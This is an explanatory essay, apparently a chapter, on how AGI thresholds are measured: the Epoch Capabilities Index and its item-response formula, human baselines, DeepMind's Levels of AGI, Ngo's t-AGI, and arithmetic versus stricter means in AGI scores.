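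The most important question for an AGI threshold is how models would do on untested tasks. Epoch's article on "Claudiness" describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

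In the deep world, however, a high score would be good evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar work, whereas in the contingent world it would mainly show that the developer had worked on the tasks in the benchmarks. Epoch counts "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's effort on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be whether results on an unusual new benchmark follow the general factor. This is hard to arrange because people outside the companies do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for it.

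A general factor can also hide a weakness that all models share. If every model scored zero on a test of long-term memory, the scores would not vary, and the analyst would have to leave the test out. The general factor could then account for 90% of the variation among models that all lacked an ability essential to AGI.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most models have not taken the same tests, which makes it difficult to place them on one scale even if a single ability dominates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this with item response theory, which psychologists and educators developed to compare students who sit different exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Epoch applies it with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

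The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the capability of the model, which is its ECI.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as C.
- α (alpha) is the slope of the benchmark, which controls how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula gives an expected score of 50% when a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty. The expected score approaches 100% as capability rises further above the difficulty and 0% as it falls further below.

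Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the formula converts 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368 into an expected WeirdML score of 59%.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
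| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point rise in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. We therefore can't tell much about how much a model has improved from a jump on one benchmark unless we also know how steeply that benchmark's scores rise with capability.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) showed how to estimate them from overlapping benchmarks. Suppose an old model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and a new model has taken the medium test and a hard one. For simplicity, all three tests have a slope of 0.1, and the medium test has a difficulty of 130.

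1. The old model scores 27% on the medium test, which puts its capability at 120. The new model scores 73%, which puts its capability at 140.
2. The old model scores 73% on the easy test, so that test must have a difficulty of 110.
3. The new model scores 27% on the hard test, so that test must have a difficulty of 150.
4. We can now predict results for tests that the models never took. The new model should score about 95% on the easy test, and the old model should score about 5% on the hard one.

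A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Without shared benchmarks linking one group of models to another, we could not tell from the scores which group was more capable.

The scores also don't determine the numbers on the scale. If we add 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same because the differences between capabilities and difficulties don't change. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Someone therefore has to choose two reference points, as with degrees Celsius. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range. Ho and colleagues had used other reference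 points, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on their scale.

The current version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores 264 models using 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch first adjusts the results so that random guessing counts as zero and corrects for known errors in a benchmark. If a model has results at several settings, Epoch uses the best. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an ECI score.

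The formula assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say "is of course not the case". They made this assumption because it was the simplest option, and it works fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

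### Why no ECI score marks AGI

The index is useful for comparing models that have never taken the same test and for tracking progress over longer periods than any one benchmark can cover. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also tried using their scale to detect sudden accelerations in progress, but this was less reliable. In simulations without any acceleration, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

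The formula does not identify a point at which a model becomes AGI. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI describes absolute ECI values as "meaningless by themselves". A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* contrasted the index with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A time horizon of two hours has a direct meaning, whereas an ECI of 150 is useful only for comparison.

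Epoch partly answers this objection by converting each ECI into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Someone could then propose that AGI begins at the ECI where a model should score 95% on every current benchmark. But the formula gives no reason to choose that point, and developers could soon introduce a harder benchmark.

A threshold on the ECI would also be unstable. Epoch recalculates all the scores as new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it. Epoch may also change the reference points. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, although the questions would be the same. The parties to a contract could avoid these problems by freezing one version of the index, but the best models would eventually score close to 100% on all its benchmarks, and the index could no longer distinguish between them.

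Another difficulty, as Epoch warns, is that a specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still have a low ECI. Epoch now calculates separate indices for some fields, and its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with an ECI of 160 for mathematics but 155 overall.

Epoch says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these intervals depend on the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do for IQ. For example, we could replace every capability and difficulty *x* with 2^(*x*/10) and rewrite the formula to compare ratios instead of differences. Every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but the step from 140 to 150 would become twice as large as the step from 130 to 140. This rescaling keeps the order of the models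 but not the relative distances between them, so an ECI score cannot show that a model is halfway to AGI.

### People and models on four axes

A single axis cannot accommodate both people and models, so adding people to the scale would not give it more meaning. Under the ECI formula, a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Most people get nearly everything right on the ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so people would rank above those models based on ARC-AGI but below them based on GPQA.

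In September 2026, researchers building on the ECI replaced its single axis with four and included nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts. Each person or model has four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for how much it depends on each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. It then compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty and converts the result into an expected score. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

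They named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA and advanced mathematics | Above every human level, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About equal to skilled generalists |
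| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | Unknown, because nobody has run the defining tests on the newest models |

The science results show why the axis names need caution. Skilled generalists scored 22% on the hardest version of GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every model on this axis since 2023 scores above all the human levels. The researchers think this reflects how much the models can recall across a whole field more than an ability to do science.

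Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, an average of about six scores per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities and weights could explain these results equally well. When the researchers ran the calculation without further assumptions, it produced two conflicting sets of axes.

The researchers therefore added two priors, assumptions that guide the calculation where data are sparse. The first required each level of human expertise to rank at least as high as the levels below it on every axis. This filled a gap in the evidence, because most tests of ordinary people use easy puzzles and most tests of experts use hard questions. The second made it likely, but not certain, that each new model in a family would be better than the one before. The runs produced the same four axes only with both priors.

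The four-axis version predicted results much better than a single axis. When the researchers predicted each score without using it in the fit, the four-axis version's advantage was about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33. It beat a four-axis version without the priors by only 107 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the extra axes. However, the comparison included both people and models, so it does not show how many axes the models alone would need.

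Even with both priors, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently but fit the data equally well. In those four runs, the human levels were lower on the agentic axis, and the best models were close to surpassing even the committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, the same four runs put the best models below the average person, while the other six put them above. The researchers say better human results would reduce the uncertainty most, especially on the agentic axis, where the human levels depend on only a handful of measurements.

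## What does "human level" mean as a standard?

The nine human levels in the four-axis study suggest that claims of "human-level" AI are incomplete without a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a particular group of people on the same tasks.

### Choices hidden in the phrase

Suppose a company announces that its system translates Japanese contracts into English at human level. What this means depends on several choices:

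- Which people did the company compare with the system? Most adults can't read Japanese, so even a poor system would beat them. A bilingual office worker is a harder comparison, and a professional legal translator is harder still.
- How much time did the people have? A translator who has a week can research obscure terms and check every clause, which is impossible in an hour.
- Which tools could they use? They might have had a dictionary, translation software or another AI system.
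- How much practice and pay did they get? Someone new to the test who earns a flat fee may do worse than someone who has practised and earns a bonus for accuracy.
- Did one person have to do everything? If the system also reads X-rays and prepares tax returns, the company could compare it with one person who attempts all three jobs, or with a specialist in each.

The choice of which people to use as the standard can change the expected date of AGI by years. Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole human range, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

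Legg co-authored three Google DeepMind papers, and even these compare AI with different groups of people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, use adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median person alive today.

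The human standard also keeps rising, as Genewein and colleagues point out, because better technology and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligent system at any task by building one and asking it to do the work. To avoid this, their definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with only the technology of 2010.

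The standard can also rise because people change their minds about which tasks count. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once machines master an ability, people stop treating it as a sign of real intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. For example, chess came to count for much less as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

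### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid. The rows show performance (how well a system does a task compared with people), and the two columns show generality (whether the system does a narrow set of tasks or a wide range of non-physical ones, including learning new skills). Level 0 is software without AI, and the other levels are as follows.

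| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
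| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023, for example, the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They think Competent AGI best fits many existing definitions of AGI, while OpenAI's definition is closer to Exceptional AGI.

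To apply the grid, we need to know who counts as a skilled adult. Morris and colleagues say, for example, that a test of English writing should compare the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The right comparison group for programming is less clear. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 80 can't program, 16 program as a hobby and 4 are professionals. A system writes better code than everyone except three of the professionals.

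| Comparison group | People the system beats | Level |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 97 of 100 | Expert |
| Everyone who can program | 17 of 20 | Competent |
| Professional programmers | 1 of 4 | Below Competent |

The system's code is the same in every row, but its level depends on the group it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues equate their definition of AGI with Competent AGI, but they use the median of all people, which is a much lower standard than Competent AGI's for any skill that few people have.

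We also need to know how many tasks the system must do at that level. The definition requires "most" tasks, which could mean 51%. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%. They leave open the exact figure, which tasks belong on the list, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

The share of people who meet a human-level standard depends heavily on how many tasks it requires them to pass. Suppose we test everyone on ten abilities whose scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, about the average for human mental tests. Around 45% of people would score above the median on at least six abilities, 18% on at least nine, and 9% on all ten. A system that matches the median person on every ability would therefore meet a standard that about nine in ten people don't.

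The comparison is even harder when each task is judged against people skilled in it. No one person would qualify for the comparison groups in surgery, Japanese translation, tax law and chip design, let alone reach the median in all four. A Competent AGI would have to match a typical practitioner in most fields, so "human level" here describes a collection of specialists.

Finally, the grid has only two columns for generality. One system might reach the Expert level on 10% of tasks and another on 45%, and neither would be an Expert AGI, although the second is far more general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) responds to this kind of problem by grading generality in levels too.

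### Stating the time and the number of people

The AI researcher Richard Ngo builds two of the missing choices into his definition. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do each task. He gives examples for different values of *t*:

| Time | Tasks on which the system would need to beat experts |
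|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| 1 day | Reviewing scientific papers, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Almost everything, because people can usually split longer projects into parts |

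In early 2023, Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, almost 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

Ngo adds the number of people to describe systems that surpass individuals. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outperform everyone on Earth working together for a year.

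Each combination of group size and time limit gives a different threshold. Some are clearly stricter than others. A system that can beat ten people who have a month for a task should also beat them when they have only a day. But we can't put all the thresholds in order. Thirty people working for one day and one person working for thirty days both put in thirty days of work, but the group would probably be better at searching an archive and the individual at writing a novel. A system might therefore beat either one without beating the other.

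Ngo's examples also differ from his definition. The definition gives experts more or less time for the same tasks, so a system that passes at one month also passes at one day. The examples use different tasks for each duration, so a system could pass at one month by writing an operating system better than experts, yet fail at one second because it is worse than they are at recognising objects at a glance.

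The two definitions also set different standards against a single opponent. A *t*-AGI has to beat most experts, while a (*t*, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual, including the best in the world. Ngo doubts that the exact standard for experts matters much, but he thinks it is important to exclude laypeople, because most have so little experience of coding or chess that beating them would mean little.

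Stating the time and the number of people makes a claim much clearer, but someone still has to choose the tasks, define "most" and say which tools people may use. Ngo deliberately leaves out how much computing power the AI may use. He expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. The time horizon, a related measure, also uses human working time.

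### How reliable are measurements of people?

A precise definition of human level is of little use if the data on human performance are poor. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks on which AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers therefore can't tell whether the original studies tested people carefully.

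Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to a choice between two answers, and tested 100 people online. The participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for most eye movements, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after they saw the image.

People averaged 67% accuracy when they glimpsed the image and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people under the first condition but only 6 did under the second. So seven models were "superhuman" or "subhuman" depending on how the researchers had tested people.

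Even the better conditions did not always show what people can do. The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 99%. The participants reached 61% at best, although they chose between just two answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. Someone who could zoom in might have found them easily.

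Human baselines also depend on participants' effort and how they were recruited. People who failed more than two of eight attention checks were excluded from the main online group, but 16 of the 100 who remained had failed at least one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, developers must also explain how they recruited them. It warns that small samples give unreliable baselines, a frequent problem in AI benchmarks.

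Small samples make percentile thresholds especially hard to test. If a system beats 10 out of 20 randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for its true rank runs from about the 27th to the 73rd percentile. Testing against the 99th percentile takes far more people, because a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%. No sample can establish that a system is better than every person, as the Superhuman level requires. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the highest human score for a similar reason, since the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

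### Does current AI already meet the human standard?

In the *Nature* comment article "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, and that critics demand more of machines than of people.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

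Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers. Few people reach the third, so it can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

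This is a good argument against demanding excellence in every field, because no individual could meet that standard. It is less effective against someone who asks for ordinary competence in areas where models are weak. People have weaknesses too, but a definition that requires a system to do "almost all" human tasks allows few of them.

Chen and colleagues also argue that intelligence does not require a body or independent goals. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. They call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that their own definition is human-centred. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans can, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, then a disembodied alien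 might be intelligent without having AGI. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly excluding physical tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing.

Other replies concern how a system produces its answers. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we can sufficiently explain what language models do by saying that engineers trained them to predict text, but that we have no such explanation for human behaviour. On this view, a machine would show general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This standard is odd because people would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, even though they would be no less capable.

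The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the argument on Daily Nous. An enormous table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could produce a perfect conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we have the further evidence that a human brain produced it. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough but would not be if we knew that many people had been making convincing fakes.

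Maudlin concludes that no performance, however good, is enough by itself to establish intelligence. Morris and colleagues would disagree, because they define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. Maudlin's point about evidence still matters under their definition. We know from experience that a person who can discuss medicine intelligently can usually also recognise when vital information is missing, but this may not hold for machines.

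*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a study in which language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to remain confident. The paper also cites medical tests in which models stayed accurate even after researchers removed key information, which suggests that they were not relying on it. Small changes to the tests made their results unstable.

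Later results have weakened other parts of this reply. Quattrociocchi and colleagues play down AI's mathematical results as proofs of isolated problems, some merely obscure, and say that models perform poorly on long tasks. Genewein and colleagues list later achievements, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results don't show whether models can detect missing information or gauge their own uncertainty. Researchers have to test those abilities directly, even though they might reasonably assume a person who had given equally good answers had them.

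## What does averaging test scores into one AGI score assume?

One way to avoid guessing at untested abilities is to test each ability separately and then combine the results, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their AGI Score. Anyone who combines results has to decide how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones, and that decision could make GPT-5's total 57% or 0%.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

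Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities ten points to reward breadth, and they divide each ability into narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 scored seven of the ten, losing two points on induction and the one for feedback.

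The score is based on task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders could reach different totals.

The table shows the two published profiles, with each ability as a percentage of its ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
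|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also relies on the 57%. Newer models would gain no points for being better at mathematics than GPT-5, which already had full marks there. A model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points as one that has mastered school algebra and calculus. A model's strengths can therefore make up for its weaknesses only up to a limit.

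Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading". Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing a system's separate scores on the ten abilities (its capability profile) along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. This comparison fits poorly with their scoring, which adds up points and so lets a system with zero on one ability still score 90%.

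### One profile, several totals

The AGI Score is the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores. It has full compensability, meaning that a gain on one ability makes up for an equal loss on any other. If GPT-5 lost 40 points on visual processing and gained 40 on long-term memory storage, its score would still be 57%.

Other ways of combining the scores give a lower total when the scores are uneven. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals (one divided by each score). The strictest rule takes the lowest score as the total. If there were only two abilities, a system that scored 90% and 10% would have an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 30%, a harmonic mean of 18% and a minimum of 10%. A system that scored 50% on both would get 50% under every rule.

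For GPT-5, almost all the disagreement between the means comes from one ability:

| Rule | All ten abilities | Without long-term memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 63% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, no matter how high the other nine scores are. Without the zero, the three means are within about ten points of one another.

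The score also depends on the weights. GPT-5 scores 57% when each of the ten abilities has a weight of 10%. It would score 63% if long-term memory storage had no weight and 51% if that weight were 20%, with the other nine abilities sharing the rest equally. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Even equal weights depend on how someone divides the mind into abilities. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory has 30% of the weight. If we merged them into one ability and weighted the eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 65%. Vision counts for more than its nominal 10%, because four of the ten points for working memory are for visual tasks.

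The choice of rule affects partial scores and which systems pass a lower cut-off, but not which systems reach 100%. No ability can score more than 100%, so under every rule in the table, a system must get full marks on everything to average 100%. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a lower cut-off to forecast AGI. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the AGI Score, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

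A cut-off of 95% rules out any system that scores zero on one of the ten abilities, because its arithmetic mean can't exceed 90%. But a system with nine perfect scores could reach 95% with only 50% on the tenth ability. Under a geometric mean it would need about 60% on that ability, and under the minimum rule it would need 95%. Someone who thinks 50% on long-term memory is too low for AGI should therefore set a minimum score for each ability, whatever the average.

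### Fourati's stricter average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance on every essential ability, and that the arithmetic mean rewards specialists. Instead of choosing one stricter rule, he uses a formula that covers a whole range of them, called the generalised mean:

AGI(*p*) = [(s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + s₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10]^(1/*p*)

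Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* controls compensability. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its value approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, so Fourati uses that. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score.

Fourati calculates the score for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. His inputs for GPT-5 average 58% rather than the published 57%, but this makes little difference.

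The zero for long-term memory storage makes the formula divide by zero when *p* is negative, and makes the whole result zero when *p* is 0. Fourati therefore raises any score below one millionth to that value, which he describes as a minimum detectable level of ability. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of the true value of zero.

That 16% depends mainly on the floor. The table shows that figure and Fourati's full measure, both recalculated from the published profile with scores written as fractions from 0 to 1.

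| Floor in place of the zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's full measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.000000000001 | 4% | 22% |

Every thousandfold cut in the floor roughly halves the geometric mean, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. We could not distinguish between these floors with any test of memory. The result also depends on the scale used for the scores. Fourati writes his formula for scores from 0 to 100, and a floor of one millionth on that scale would give about 10%. We get 16% only if we apply the floor to scores written as fractions.

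Fourati's full measure is much steadier, which is a good reason to prefer it to a geometric mean with a floor. But it depends heavily on the range of *p* used for averaging. If a system scores zero on any ability, its results are close to zero for most negative values of *p*, so including them mainly lowers the average. GPT-5 would score about 45% if we averaged from 0 to 1, but about 12% if we averaged from −3 to 1. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range that penalises imbalance without making the score depend on the weakest ability alone. That choice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from anything about intelligence.

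The measure can also penalize a single weakness harshly. The system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory storage would get about 38%, less than a system that scored 40% on everything. Most employers would probably prefer the first system, even if they had to give it the same background information every day.

Stricter averaging can also produce very low scores when we apply it to the narrower skills within each ability. Fourati finds that GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 19% with a weighted geometric mean and about 5% with an unweighted one, because the model scored zero for learning rules from feedback. He concludes that even his 24% is probably too generous. But the same method would penalise people. The hearing tests cover speech sounds, speech recognition, voice, rhythm and musical judgement. With the unweighted method and a floor of one millionth, someone who was perfect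 at four of these but couldn't keep a beat at all would get about 6% for hearing. The more finely we divide abilities, the more likely any person or machine is to have a zero somewhere.

Fourati also supports his measure by comparing it with difficult benchmarks. A version of GPT-5 scored roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% on his measure than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a hard reasoning test, close to its 7% on his measure. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. A comparison with school mathematics would have favoured a much higher number.

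He accepts that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence. He advises reporting the arithmetic mean together with a stricter measure, so that readers can see how much a system can do and how uneven its abilities are.

### When can a strength make up for a weakness?

The right way to combine scores depends on how tasks combine abilities. Suppose an assistant succeeds 90% of the time when it has to read a document and 40% when it has to remember an earlier conversation. If half of its tasks need only reading and the other half only memory, it will complete 65% of them, which is the arithmetic mean of the two scores. If every task needs both, and the failures are independent, it will complete 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

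The geometric mean of the two success rates is 60%, so it doesn't predict the 36% either. But it ranks systems in the same order as multiplying the rates would, because it is a root of the product. A geometric mean therefore makes sense for ranking systems on work in which every step must succeed. Most jobs combine such work with separate tasks that each use a different ability, for which an arithmetic mean makes sense.

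Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another. He cites the correlations between people's test scores, and evidence that limits on working memory or mental speed can hold back reasoning. The evidence about these limits is better, because scores can correlate even if a weakness in one ability doesn't block the others.

Even for one person, how much a weak ability matters can depend on the task. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. This hardly affected his IQ, which remained above average, but it kept him from living independently and from doing many things that require keeping track of events from day to day.

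Khoja and Hiscott describe AI models whose poor vision seems to hold back their reasoning. The best models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. When researchers described the same patterns in words, the models' scores rose by 15 to 40 points and exceeded most people's. Enlarging the ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic also made models do much worse. These models could apparently reason about the patterns but had trouble seeing them.

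This means that one weakness can lower a combined score several times, as poor vision did for GPT-5 in visual processing, working memory and probably induction. It also means that a weak ability blocks the others only when there is no way around it. A written description can get around poor vision in a puzzle, but it would be of little use to a robot that has to catch a falling glass.

### Do search and notes count as memory?

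Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and discuss two that concern memory. The first uses a long context window, the text a model can take into account at once, in place of long-term memory storage. For example, a programmer can paste in an entire codebase instead of expecting the model to remember it. The second lets a model search for facts that it can't reliably recall from training.

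They don't accept long contexts or search as a full substitute. Long contexts are expensive, can overload a model's attention and don't work for tasks that build up information over days or weeks. Search finds facts in a database, but it doesn't give a model a changing memory of its own experiences. Khoja and Hiscott add that a model with a long context still starts over with every new session.

Giving credit for the use of notes and search could raise GPT-5's AGI Score by up to 14 points, from 57% to 71%. GPT-5 lost ten points for long-term memory storage and four for hallucination, which means stating false information as fact. It would regain all 14 if notes fully replaced long-term memory storage and search eliminated hallucination.

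Whether a system's use of tools should count depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know which jobs a system can do should allow the tools it would have at work. People use notebooks, calendars and search engines too, and an accountant who looks up a tax rate can still do accounting. Someone who wants to compare a machine's mind with a person's has a good reason to forbid tools, as most memory tests do for people. Either choice is fair if the model and the people follow the same rules, but it would be unfair to compare a model that can search its notes with people who had to answer from memory.

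Part of the disagreement is factual, and researchers can test it. Notes can easily preserve an address or a client's favourite font, but it is less obvious that they can replace what an employee learns from a month of practice. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, took a step towards testing this. It had language models control a simulated humanoid robot and let them practise each of ten tasks five times. The models then had to do the tasks in new rooms with different lighting, keeping only the notes and code they had written. Comparing these results with those of models that had no notes would show how much the notes helped. Repeating the test after weeks of varied work would come closer to testing long-term memory.

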